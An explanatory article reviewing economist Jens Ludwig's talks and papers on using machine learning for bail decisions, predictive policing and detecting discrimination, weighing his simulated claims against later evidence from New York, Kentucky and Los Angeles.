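# Jens Ludwig's interviews, podcasts and talks on algorithms in public decision-making

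## Who Ludwig is and where Ludwig speaks about algorithms

Jens Ludwig is an economist at the University of Chicago who studies crime and, since the mid-2010s, the use of machine learning in public decisions such as bail. He directs the university's Crime Lab, a research center that works with city governments and nonprofits to find out which policies reduce violence. For about a decade he has explained this work on algorithms to general audiences in talks, magazine articles and public events.

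Ludwig's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 1994 doctorate in economics from Duke University, thirteen years teaching public policy at Georgetown University, and a move to Chicago in 2007. His early research was mostly about guns and poor neighborhoods. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which dates from 2008, lists Ludwig among its founders. In 2014 the lab won a $1 million award from the MacArthur Foundation.

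The lab became known for its randomized trials. Its first project tested Becoming a Man, a program in which teenage boys in violent parts of Chicago practice noticing their snap reactions before acting on them. There wasn't enough money for every eligible boy, so a lottery decided who got a place, and the researchers could measure the program's effect by comparing the boys who were offered a place with those who weren't. Ludwig said in 2025 on *Big Brains*, a University of Chicago podcast, that arrests for violent crime were 50 percent lower among the boys who took part.

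Ludwig's longest collaboration in this field is with Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who works on the psychology of decisions. It too began with causal questions. Their first joint paper, written with Jeffrey Kling in 2011, was about experiments for evaluating policy, and both men later worked on the Becoming a Man research. In 2015 they turned to prediction with Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The main bail study and a paper on discrimination and algorithms followed in 2018. In 2024 Ludwig and Mullainathan published a paper on using machine learning to generate hypotheses, or ideas worth testing.

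Ludwig also sat on the advisory board of the "Bail Lab" at the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice from 2015 to 2021. His lab, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, worked with the city to update its pretrial release assessment, aiming to identify the many low-risk defendants whom judges could release without bail. It also developed a system with the Chicago police that uses data to identify officers who may need support. When Ludwig compares algorithms with judges in public, he has both close knowledge of the problem and a stake in the answer, because his lab helped build an algorithm for a court system.

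### The pretrial release decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. This pretrial release decision comes before any finding of guilt and is not supposed to be a punishment. The judge needs to predict whether the person, if released, will come back to court and whether the police will arrest them again before the case ends. Some courts give the judge a score from a risk assessment tool, a formula or algorithm that estimates the chance of one or both of these events.

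The judge may release someone who then commits a crime, which harms a victim, or misses a court date, which delays the case. The judge may also jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble. That person loses their liberty without having been convicted, often along with a job or a home, and the public pays for the cell. This second mistake is harder to notice. A crime by a released defendant leaves a police record, but nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this gap in the data the selective labels problem, and it makes any comparison between judges and algorithms difficult.

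Suppose a defendant has a probability *p* of committing a crime if released, the crime would do harm *C*, and detention does harm *D*. If we compare only these harms, jail makes sense only when *p* × *C* is greater than *D*. A better algorithm gives a better estimate of *p*, but it doesn't determine how to weigh harm to a victim against nights in a cell. Someone has to make that judgment before using the score to decide whether to jail the defendant.

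### Umbrellas and rain dances

Machine learning is a set of methods by which a computer finds the patterns in past cases that best predict an outcome, and applies them to new cases. For example, a computer can use the files of past defendants, and a record of what each did after release, to estimate the chance that a new defendant will miss court.

The case for using such methods in government rests on a distinction drawn in *Prediction Policy Problems*, a five-page paper for economists that Kleinberg and Ludwig published in 2015 with Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, a physician then at Harvard Medical School. The paper gives the example of two officials. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, which only requires knowing how likely rain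 is. A prediction policy problem is a public decision like the second, which depends on forecasting an outcome rather than estimating what an intervention would cause.

The paper puts this into one line of calculus. Let *X*₀ be the decision, *Y* the outcome (rain) and π the payoff. The value of changing the decision a little is then

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ (*Y*) + ∂π/∂*Y* × ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀

The first term is the decision's direct benefit. Calculating it requires a prediction of *Y*, since an umbrella is worth more in a downpour. The second term is the decision's effect on the outcome multiplied by the value of that effect, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which does not change the weather, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which is worth nothing unless it brings rain. Most real policies have both a direct benefit and an effect on the outcome.

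Kleinberg and colleagues argue that economists had concentrated on causal questions, such as whether a rain dance works, and used the same tools for prediction questions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, where they work badly. Ordinary least squares, the standard regression method, aims for estimates that are right on average. Suppose it estimates that one factor has an effect of 1, give or take 0.001, and another an effect of 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, but the method uses the full 4 in every forecast. Shrinking it toward zero would improve the forecasts, because this adds a small systematic error but removes much more random error. Machine learning does this deliberately by penalizing complicated models. It sets the size of the penalty by fitting the model on part of the data and checking its forecasts on the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that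 a model tuned this way gives no useful guarantee about the weight it puts on any single factor, so it may forecast well who will miss court without showing what would get them there.

The worked example in the paper comes from medicine. Hip and knee replacements take months to recover from, so surgery does little for a patient who dies within the year. From a sample of 7.4 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance program for the elderly, the researchers took the 98,090 who had a replacement in 2010. About 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months later, which suggests that few operations are wasted. The average conceals a small group at very high risk. Using 3,305 facts from insurance claims made before the surgery, the model sorted patients by their chance of dying, and the riskiest 1 percent accounted for about a tenth of all the futile operations. (The text puts the death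 rate in this group at 56 percent and the results table at 43.5 percent. Only the lower figure fits with a tenth.)

The researchers then ran a policy simulation, which used past data to estimate what would have happened under a different decision rule. If surgeons had operated on eligible patients at ordinary risk instead of the riskiest tenth, Medicare would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million to patients who stood to benefit. The same rule would have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. A better forecast does not eliminate this second kind of error, either here or in bail court. The rule would have delayed surgery for between three and four of these patients for each futile operation avoided, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the wait is.

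Near the end, the paper gives bail as another example. It cites its authors' own study, then unpublished, for the claim that machine learning can "dramatically improve upon judges' predictions" and substantially reduce crime. It also lists teacher hiring, restaurant inspections and loans, among other cases, and describes such problems as common and neglected.

Bail fits the umbrella example only in part. The benefit of detaining someone depends on what that person would otherwise do, which is a matter for prediction. But detention also affects what the person does, while an umbrella has no effect on the rain. Detention prevents some crimes while it lasts, and a lost job or apartment may make crime more likely afterward. In the surgery example, the authors could largely avoid the causal question by excluding deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused. No similar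 exclusion is available for bail. Ranking defendants by risk is a prediction problem, but working out how detention harms them, and everyone else later, is still a causal one. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a related difficulty, which is that people change their behavior once police or regulators change the algorithms that direct enforcement. They present this as an interesting subject for theory. It is also a practical worry for an official who relies on the forecast, because the behavior being predicted can change in response to the algorithm.

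### Appearances about algorithms and appearances about guns

Ludwig has discussed algorithms publicly mostly outside the podcasts where listeners are now most likely to come across him. His CV lists a December 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*, written with Kleinberg and Mullainathan, on solving social problems with machine learning. In the late 2010s he presented the bail research in a TEDx talk, *Man vs Machine Learning*, and in a talk at Google. In 2019 he spoke at Harvard on whether algorithms discriminate, and that September he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about the same subject in the *Boston Globe*. In 2020 he gave a keynote at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany on machine learning in labor, education and health economics. From 2023 his presentations turned to hypothesis generation and the use of algorithms across government.

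In November 2019 Ludwig organized and moderated a session in Denver for the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a professional society. The speakers included Mullainathan and Elizabeth Glazer of the New York mayor's criminal justice office. The program for APPAM's *Super Session* (2019) introduces the subject with the 2015 argument, but without the umbrella example: analysts have long helped to answer causal questions, but countless decisions depend on a prediction, such as which students will drop out or which defendants will reoffend. The program also lists the pitfalls as a topic for discussion.

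The other, much larger group of appearances concerns guns. In April 2025 Ludwig published *Unforgiving Places*, which argues that most American shootings begin as arguments and that policy has wrongly treated them as calculated acts. Almost all the interviews with him from April 2025 to January 2026 listed in ivy.fm's podcast directory, *Podcasts about Jens Ludwig*, are about this book. Social Science Bites (2025) and Chicago Booth Review's *What the Right and Left Get Wrong About Gun Violence* also introduced him in connection with gun violence. In the long interview for University of Chicago Magazine's *A fighting chance*, he recounted the early history of the Crime Lab without mentioning algorithms.

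Neither of the two episodes of the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*, from 2021 and 2025, covers bail or prediction algorithms. The closest either comes is a remark in the 2025 episode about an AI-driven simulator that trains Chicago police officers to question their first impressions. In the 2021 episode, Ludwig called crime policy "just so non data driven", but by data he mainly meant randomized trials. The reading lists for People I (Mostly) Admire's *A Solution to America's Gun Problem* (2025) and The Atlantic's *Why Is One Chicago Neighborhood Twice as Deadly as Another?* (2025) consist of work on guns, neighborhoods and behavior. Probable Causation describes its September 2025 bonus episode only as a conversation about the book.

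The one clear exception is a conversation with the economist Steven Davis, which the Hoover Institution (2025) recorded in April 2025. In the second half, on low-cost ways to reduce shootings, Ludwig defended predictive policing, the use of statistical models to decide where officers patrol. He began with a liquor store on Chicago's South Side that stays open until midnight, when most others close at nine or ten. People who have grudges and have been drinking come to it from all over the area, he said, and the violence that follows is easy to foresee. He argued that much gun violence is similarly predictable by time and place, yet cities have grown hesitant to use data to decide where to send police and violence interrupters, the outreach workers who try to calm disputes.

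His evidence was a randomized trial in which the Los Angeles Police Department deployed extra officers in both arms. A statistical model chose where they went in one arm, and people chose by intuition in the other. According to Ludwig, the model roughly doubled the crime that a given number of police prevented, without changing the racial composition of the people arrested. He called the cost of building such a model "a rounding error" next to what cities spend on policing.

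The trial is better evidence than a simulation because officers followed the forecasts and the researchers could see what happened to crime. It shows less about race than a listener might suppose, because it compared the model with existing human judgment. An unchanged mix of arrests means only that the model did not make matters worse. If the old patrols burdened Black or Latino residents too heavily, patrols with the same mix of arrests would not fix that. Ludwig also gave a second reply that does not depend on the trial. He said that most of the people whose lives better targeting would save live in minority communities, where shootings are concentrated.

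Davis asked why the idea was so controversial. Ludwig pointed to distrust of the police and to a wider reaction against technology, which he thought was partly a response to real cases in which technology had widened racial disparities. He added that the United States has no Food and Drug Administration for public policy that requires a randomized trial before a government adopts a program, so people have reason to fear that a tool that worked in Los Angeles will be badly run somewhere else. He had made the same comparison with medicine on *Big Brains* in 2021, when discussing social programs. Requiring a randomized trial is a demanding standard for algorithms. The Los Angeles trial meets it, at least for Los Angeles, but the Medicare savings that Ludwig and his co-authors calculated in 2015 do not, because no surgeon ever used the model to choose a patient.

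## How Ludwig presented the bail study in talks of the late 2010s

Ludwig's main public account of the bail study is *Man vs Machine Learning*, an 18-minute talk at TEDxPennsylvaniaAvenue, an independently organized TED-style event in Washington. The talk's headline numbers come from a simulation, as did the Medicare savings of 2015. He most likely gave it on February 9, 2017. The Aspen Institute's *One Nation, Indivisible* gives that date for another speaker's talk at the event, and Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, gives February 9 for a third. Ludwig's figures also match a working paper that the research team released in 2017, which suggests that he did not speak at the earlier edition, held one June, that Law Street Media's *TED Talks* describes.

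### The watermelon, Netflix and the banana slicer

Ludwig begins with a story about a long drive from New York to New England, when he asked a friend who was a medical professor to name the biggest mistake the friend had ever made. The friend had been working in an emergency room when a man came in with chest pain. A blood test that helps to predict heart attacks came back above the threshold, and the usual next step was intensive care. The rest of the team had seen only the chart and wanted to move the man at once. But the friend had gone to the waiting room and seen him calmly eating a watermelon. He persuaded the team to wait, and half an hour later the man went into cardiac arrest.

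Ludwig's lesson is that vivid but irrelevant information easily distracts people. The story makes the idea clear but is poor evidence for it, because the friend was asked for a mistake and had no reason to mention the times when doctors looked in on a patient and correctly overruled a false alarm.

Ludwig then says that judges have a harder job than the doctor, because they don't even get a blood test. They get a stack of manila files with the current charge and the criminal record, and have to make the prediction in their heads. When they go home to watch a film, Netflix uses some of the most sophisticated machine learning in the world to help them choose one.

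The joke is somewhat unfair to the courts. The description of Ludwig's talk goes further, saying that judges work with the technology of the 20th century, "or even the 19th or 18th centuries for that matter". McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that Kentucky has scored defendants' risk with a formula since 1976. New York also already had a pretrial assessment for Ludwig's lab to update. These were simple points systems, and Ludwig was actually proposing to replace them with something that predicts better.

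To explain how machine learning works, Ludwig reads out joke reviews of a plastic banana slicer. One customer complains that the slicer curves from left to right while all of his bananas bend the other way. Anyone can tell that this review is negative, and early computer scientists tried to program computers to do the same by listing the words they would expect in good and bad reviews. On a set of film reviews, half positive and half negative, this method was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People are bad at seeing how their own minds do such tasks, which Ludwig says psychologists call the introspection illusion.

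The researchers made progress when they stopped trying to copy human reasoning. They gave the computer many reviews with their star ratings and let it find the words that best separated good from bad. Ludwig says accuracy rose to about 95 percent, but he doesn't name the study. Doaa Abu-Elyounes used the same example in a talk to introduce the same bail research, and the figure for the second method is 80 percent in Joho the Blog's notes on that talk.

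Ludwig then applies the method to bail. He spends the middle of the talk on how the two tasks differ. Every film review in his example has a star rating, but the court records have no outcome for anyone the judge jailed.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper Ludwig co-wrote, points out that the defendants whom judges released are not a random sample of all defendants, so an algorithm that does well on them might do badly on the rest.

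The first part of Ludwig's two-part answer is that information is missing only when the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, because nobody knows what that person would have done. Nothing is missing when the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, since a person in jail can't skip court or commit a crime in the city. (This leaves out anything that jail makes people more likely to do afterward.) So researchers can test an algorithm fairly as long as it only adds people to those the judge jailed.

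The second part is that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. Two judges with similar cases but different release rates can therefore be compared. In the talk, Ludwig uses one judge who releases 90 percent of defendants and another who releases 80 percent. He doesn't say how many of those defendants offend, so the counts of offenders below are invented.

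Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 offend. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 offend. If the algorithm jailed the 100 people it rated riskiest among the lenient judge's 900, 45 of them would be people who offended after that judge released them.

| Who decides | Released | Offend after release |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
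| Strict judge | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 800 | 90 |

In this example, jailing 100 more people prevents 23 offenses when the strict judge chooses them and 45 when the algorithm does. Choosing them at random would prevent about 15, since 15 percent of the 900 people the lenient judge released offended. All of these outcomes are in the records because the algorithm chose only from people who had gone free.

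The method depends on the two judges having similar cases, which is why random assignment matters. The lenient judge still picked the first 100 people to jail, so the last row of the table measures a judge and an algorithm together. The table doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed.

### Twenty-five percent less crime

Ludwig says that, "having solved the evaluation problem," the team could run policy simulations. In these simulations, following the algorithm would cut the crime rate by "fully 25%" without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime.

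Ludwig's numbers match those in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the working paper that became the main bail study of 2018. The paper gives 24.8 percent and 42.0 percent, but it has "up to" before the first figure where Ludwig has "fully". The New York data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, and the published analysis uses 554,689 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. Judges released about 74 percent of them. The team found similar results in a national dataset.

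Both numbers depend on estimates of how people whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, not on the comparison of lenient and strict judges. To reduce the jail population by 42 percent, the algorithm has to release some of these people, and the data don't include their outcomes. The same is true of the 25 percent, because the algorithm keeps the number of people in jail constant by swapping some of them for others. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes mainly from released defendants who looked similar on paper. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, explains that for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, the study simulates several possibilities, based on different assumptions about how far judges had acted on something that isn't in the file, such as a defendant's behavior in the courtroom.

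That is a reasonable way to deal with missing data, and the authors tested how much their assumptions mattered. But a listener would probably conclude from the talk that comparing judges had solved the problem and that the 25 and 42 percent figures followed from the comparison. Ludwig uses the words "policy simulations" once and says they "suggest" what would happen, but then describes the gains as what "you'd be able to" achieve. The qualification is easily lost in retelling. In the notes on Abu-Elyounes's talk, the algorithms "reduced violent crime by 25%", as if a court had used them.

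The 25 percent figure refers to failure to appear in court, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "crime" as shorthand. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that New York judges decide on release by predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear. Someone who hears that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter will think of robberies sooner than missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also report reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, so the broader claim has support too.

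### Whether judges are distracted

Ludwig explains the gains by returning to the emergency room. He says the data show that judges are "getting distracted by irrelevant but very salient information", especially in the highest-risk cases. The paper puts this more cautiously, saying that a key problem "appears to be" that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. The team reached this conclusion by training a second algorithm to predict what judges would decide rather than what defendants would do. If a model of a judge's usual habits chooses better than the judge, the judge's departures from those habits are probably making decisions worse.

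Researchers can see the departures but not what caused them. A judge may have reacted to a defendant's clothes, or may have known something important that nobody had entered in the database. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines this problem among judges in Harris County, Texas. The researchers took a sample of decisions that their data couldn't explain and read the hearing records and probable cause forms by hand. Every decision in the sample could be explained by an error in the data, charges in another county that the dataset left out, or details of the case that the judge had mentioned. So these judges were not acting at random, but they were not necessarily good forecasters, since a detail can be real and still have no bearing on whether someone will come back to court. The study also found that judges differed in how they reached decisions, so a defendant's outcome can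 depend on which judge hears the case.

Better support for Ludwig comes from courts where judges had an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. If judges see important things that are missing from the data, their overrides should improve on the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. What most of these judges saw in court did not help them improve on the algorithm. The other 10 percent are a reason not to take discretion away from every judge.

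The economist Ashesh Rambachan took a different approach in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). Researchers can't see a judge's priorities, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may only mean that the judge cares more about keeping people out of jail. Rambachan developed a statistical test to distinguish the two. In effect, it checks whether a judge who predicted accurately could have made the same decisions under some consistent set of priorities. If not, the judge is making systematic mistakes about risk.

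Rambachan applied the test to 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make such mistakes. Courthouse News misread this to mean that replacing judges with algorithms would be "20% more accurate". The 20 percent is a share of judges and doesn't measure how much better an algorithm would do. It is also a minimum, so some of the other 80 percent may make such mistakes too.

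The estimate supports Ludwig's basic claim that some judges predict badly, without assuming that all judges want the same thing. It gives less support for the size of the gains. Rambachan considers only missed court dates and writes that replacing judges altogether "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective". The estimate is also not a fully independent check, because it uses the same New York records as the bail study, and Rambachan and Ludwig co-wrote a report on the question that year. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and critic of such tools, raised an objection that more accurate forecasts would not answer. She told Courthouse News that when to jail someone is a political and philosophical matter on which people don't agree, and that "an algorithm is the opposite of a conversation".

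### What Kentucky's judges did with a score

Ludwig's simulation assumes that courts release and jail people in the order the algorithm recommends. Real judges can ignore an algorithm's recommendations, as judges in Kentucky have done.

In the spring of 2011 the state's formula awarded points for factors such as a pending case (7 points) or a previous failure to appear. Judges saw only whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. McKay reports that 90 percent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in 32 percent of those cases. That June the legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the formula and its predictions stayed the same.

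Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of the recommendation. A defendant with 13 points, at the top of the moderate group, got the lenient recommendation. One with 14 points was classed as high risk and did not, although the two were almost equally risky. After the law, judges became more lenient with defendants just below the cutoff and treated those just above it as before. McKay puts the increase in lenient decisions at 50 percent. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), a later version of the research, reports 30 to 40 percent.

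Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but after 2011 the judge could blame the legislature. This is quite different from the story of the distracted doctor, because judges who jail people for fear of headlines may already know that the risk is low, and a better prediction won't make them more willing to release anyone.

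The effect on jails was smaller than reformers had hoped. According to a 2018 American Constitution Society brief, the risk tools introduced in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied widely in how closely they followed them. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns bail decisions for defendants near the cutoff, not the total number of people incarcerated.

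Kentucky also tried a program that left much less to judges, automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offenses without requiring bail. Albright (2025) estimates that this cut the hours people spent in detention by 43 percent, close to the 42 percent in Ludwig's simulation. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The program reduced detention by 26 days for each additional missed appearance. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but the simulation projected a similar reduction without one. The program doesn't directly test the simulation, since it released everyone in a category and didn't use machine learning to choose among them. A good algorithm ought to do better, but nobody can say how much better until a court tries one and measures the result.

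### Untested tools and the car

Ludwig told the audience that building the algorithm was "not so hard", since anyone can download the software for free, but that without a randomized trial it is difficult to find out whether the algorithm makes the world better. Courts can't test changes as easily as Netflix, which does everything online. Ludwig said that many people who wanted to bring machine learning into public policy were tempted to skip testing and put their tools straight into use. He called that a mistake, because it is "very possible" to unintentionally build a tool that makes things worse.

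Laura Arnold, whose philanthropy funds policy research, made a similar argument at the same event. She asked for more randomized trials and for better evidence before governments spend money. By that standard the bail algorithm was only partly tested. Ludwig's team had checked its forecasts against past cases with unusual care, but had not yet seen how judges would respond to it, which turned out to matter a great deal in Kentucky.

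After a passage on race, Ludwig closes by asking the audience to imagine going back to the start of the 20th century and telling people about a new technology that would soon become a leading cause of death and do great damage to the environment. He thinks few in the audience would say that the world should have refused the car, since life without it would be much poorer. There would also be no road trips, the subject with which he opened the talk. He concludes that the question for the next ten years is how to adopt machine learning in public policy, rather than whether to.

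Ludwig is candid about harm in this comparison, which is unusual in a talk promoting a technology. But he assumes what he needs to show. We know the car was worth having because we have used it for a century, and he picked an invention that succeeded. Nobody in 2017 had comparable experience of bail algorithms. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with his own warning. A city that tests a tool and finds it does harm should not adopt it, so "whether" remains a good question for any particular tool. Ludwig's version works better as a claim about the whole field, because courts had already used some forms of prediction for decades.

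### Other talks from the same years

In August 2017 Ludwig gave a related talk in Chicago for the university's Harris School of Public Policy. Ginocchio's (2017) summary in *University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy* has the same account of machine learning, with face recognition in place of banana slicers, and the same pairing of "potential" and "pitfalls". He also gave a talk at Harvard on personalized policies, which the Harvard Kennedy School's *Jens Ludwig* summarizes. He discussed how machine learning can help match people with the policies that suit them, whereas researchers who run randomized trials usually recommend whatever works best on average.

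Ludwig's lecture at Google, *Machine Learning in the Criminal Justice Systems*, went online in about 2018 and runs for 45 minutes, more than twice as long as the TEDx talk. The subject given in its description is broader, covering the use of machine learning to reduce crime in Chicago and its use in other areas of policy. In June 2019 Ludwig joined a panel in the World Science Festival's *Outsourcing Humanity* on whether algorithms make better decisions than people. The organizers answered that algorithms often do, and that "this train has left the station".

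Ludwig has since described the goal more modestly. According to a project page at the UChicago Data Science Institute, governments will use AI to aid decisions, not to make them, and in the bail research humans on balance made the machine's predictions worse. If both statements are right, much of the simulated gain depends on persuading judges to overrule the algorithm less often, or only with good reason.

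Chicago Humanities reused much of the TEDx description to advertise *AI and Criminal Justice*, an event with Ludwig in a public lecture series. The blurb repeats the lines about 700,000 people in jail and judges with 18th-century technology almost word for word, and adds how AI can help reduce gun violence as a topic. The organizers' page has no date or recording, but it lists a professorship that Ludwig took up after the TEDx talk, so the event came later.

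## How Ludwig answers the charge that algorithms discriminate

Near the end of the TEDx talk, Ludwig turns to the worry that an algorithm could reduce crime at the expense of fairness. In the city he studied, he says, 89 percent of the people in jail are minorities, far above their share of the population. He concedes that the critics have a point, because a release rule that ignores this disparity can make it "a little bit worse". But Ludwig says a rule designed with race in mind could reduce crime, the jail population and racial disparities all at once.

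The claim is based on the bail study, which simulated several versions of the algorithm. Each version in the table would jail as many people as the judges did.

| Who decides | Black or Hispanic share of people jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 88.9% | – |
| Algorithm, no adjustment for race | 90.1% | 24.7% |
| Algorithm, matched to the judges' racial mix | 88.9% | 24.6% |
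| Algorithm, matched to the racial mix of all defendants | 82.0% | 23.0% |

The researchers brought the share down to 82 percent by ranking white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and jailing no more Black or Hispanic defendants once each group reached a set number. This reduced the gain only slightly. The table shows only two of Ludwig's three improvements, but the third is plausible because a court could accept a smaller fall in missed court dates and jail fewer people.

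Ludwig's explanation of the result is less convincing. He calls race an "irrelevant but highly salient piece of information in the courtroom" and says the algorithm isn't prone to such distractions. Distraction may explain why some judges are biased, but it doesn't explain why the disparity fell in the simulation. The unadjusted algorithm had no data on anyone's race, and it jailed a slightly larger share of minority defendants than the judges did. The disparity fell only when the researchers used race to decide whom to jail. A court that did the same would jail some white defendants while releasing Black or Hispanic defendants with a higher predicted risk, which would invite a legal challenge. Its jail population would also still be 82 percent minority, because 82 percent of the people the police bring to court are minorities.

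### Inspecting an algorithm instead of a motive

Ludwig addressed the legal side of the charge in a talk, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, on September 23, 2019. According to the abstract published by Harvard Kennedy School, algorithms with the right safeguards can be "a potential positive force for equity". He makes the full argument in a paper of the same name, written with Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Sunstein.

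US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that unfair motives are hard to prove when a person makes the decision, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. Statistics help only up to a point. In one experiment, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. This is good evidence that employers discriminate, but it doesn't prove that a particular employer turned down a particular applicant because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a death penalty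 case, the Supreme Court required proof of discrimination in the individual case.

An algorithm gives a court more to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "trainer", which learns from past cases, from the "screener", the resulting formula for scoring new people. Whoever builds the trainer has to choose the outcome to predict, the information it may use, the past cases it learns from and the learning procedure. They argue that bias enters through these choices, and a company can keep a record of each one. Anyone with access to the screener can also run it to see what it does, even when it is too complicated for anyone to predict its behavior from the code.

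Suppose a firm's screener scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 70. (The paper suggests the test below; the scores are invented.) A woman without a high school diploma scores 66 and sues. An auditor enters her application again, changing only the diploma, and the score rises to 73, so she would have been interviewed if she had one. The auditor can repeat this for every applicant to see whether the diploma keeps out more women than men, then retrain the model without it and measure how much accuracy falls. If the loss is tiny, the firm will have trouble defending its use of diplomas as a business necessity. A manager who rejected the same woman couldn't reliably say whether a diploma would have changed the decision.

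None of this works unless the firm has kept the data and the model. The authors want the law to require this, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, a later version of the argument, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) concede that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination. So their optimistic claim is about a legal system they hope to see, while many critics are describing tools already in use.

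Changing one input is also a weaker test for race than for a diploma. If the screener never receives an applicant's race, changing it has no effect on the score, yet an address or an arrest record may serve as a proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used New York bail data to study a machine learning algorithm trained without race or ethnicity. It recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. An auditor who only switched the race on each file would have missed this gap. To detect it, the economists had to use differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

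This is the strongest evidence against Ludwig's suggestion that algorithms avoid the problem because they aren't distracted by race. It is weaker evidence against his view that an algorithm's bias is easier to fix than a person's. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, the same economists, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), later showed how an algorithm's builder can measure and remove this kind of discrimination.

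### Arrest records and the case for letting algorithms see race

Many critics argue that an algorithm trained on police records will reproduce police practices. Kleinberg and colleagues respond with the example of an invented city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate and the police arrest every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false, so Black residents have longer arrest records. An algorithm without access to race has to give every arrest the same weight, so it overestimates the chance that Black defendants will miss court. If the algorithm can use race, it can correct this error by giving less weight to Black defendants' arrests, which are less predictive.

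Ludwig and his coauthors also tested this on real data, from a national survey that followed students from eighth grade into their twenties. They simulated college admissions with the share of admitted students who earned low grades fixed at 14 percent. Black students made up 7 percent of the class when the algorithm ignored race and 19 percent when it used race. The sample included only 469 Black students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. In 2019 Ludwig and his coauthors already expected courts to be "very uncomfortable" with this use of race, and the legal obstacle has grown since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

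The example of the false arrests relies on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that the record of who missed court is accurate. That is reasonable for court attendance. But if the algorithm predicts rearrest, the same police produce both the information it learns from and the outcome it tries to predict. False arrests would then make Black defendants look riskier in both, and knowing their race wouldn't reveal the error.

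Chicago Booth Review describes research by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford on 13 US jurisdictions that had adopted or used predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal police practices. In nine of them, the prediction systems had access to data that those practices may have shaped. Other researchers found that a model based on PredPol, a widely used policing product, could create a feedback loop. Officers go where the model sends them and record more crime there, and those records lead the model to send them back. Filtering the new data reduced the problem.

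Ludwig and Mullainathan propose predicting serious offenses, where officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest, or using convictions in place of arrests. Both would help but not fully solve the problem, since people whom the police never stop are unlikely to be convicted of anything. Ludwig's best evidence on policing remains the Los Angeles trial, in which patrols of average length reduced crime by 7.4 percent when the algorithm chose the locations and by 3.5 percent when analysts did. Two of the researchers cofounded PredPol, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the result.

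### Vaccines, phones and badly built tools

By 2021 Ludwig was putting more weight on the difference between good and bad algorithms. In an interview for the Chicago Booth article *Law and Order and Data*, he said that people can sensibly ask whether a vaccine works because it is one clearly defined thing, whereas AI is a name for many tools that differ enormously in quality and in how carefully their builders have dealt with problems such as discrimination. The challenge, he said, is to get "more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones".

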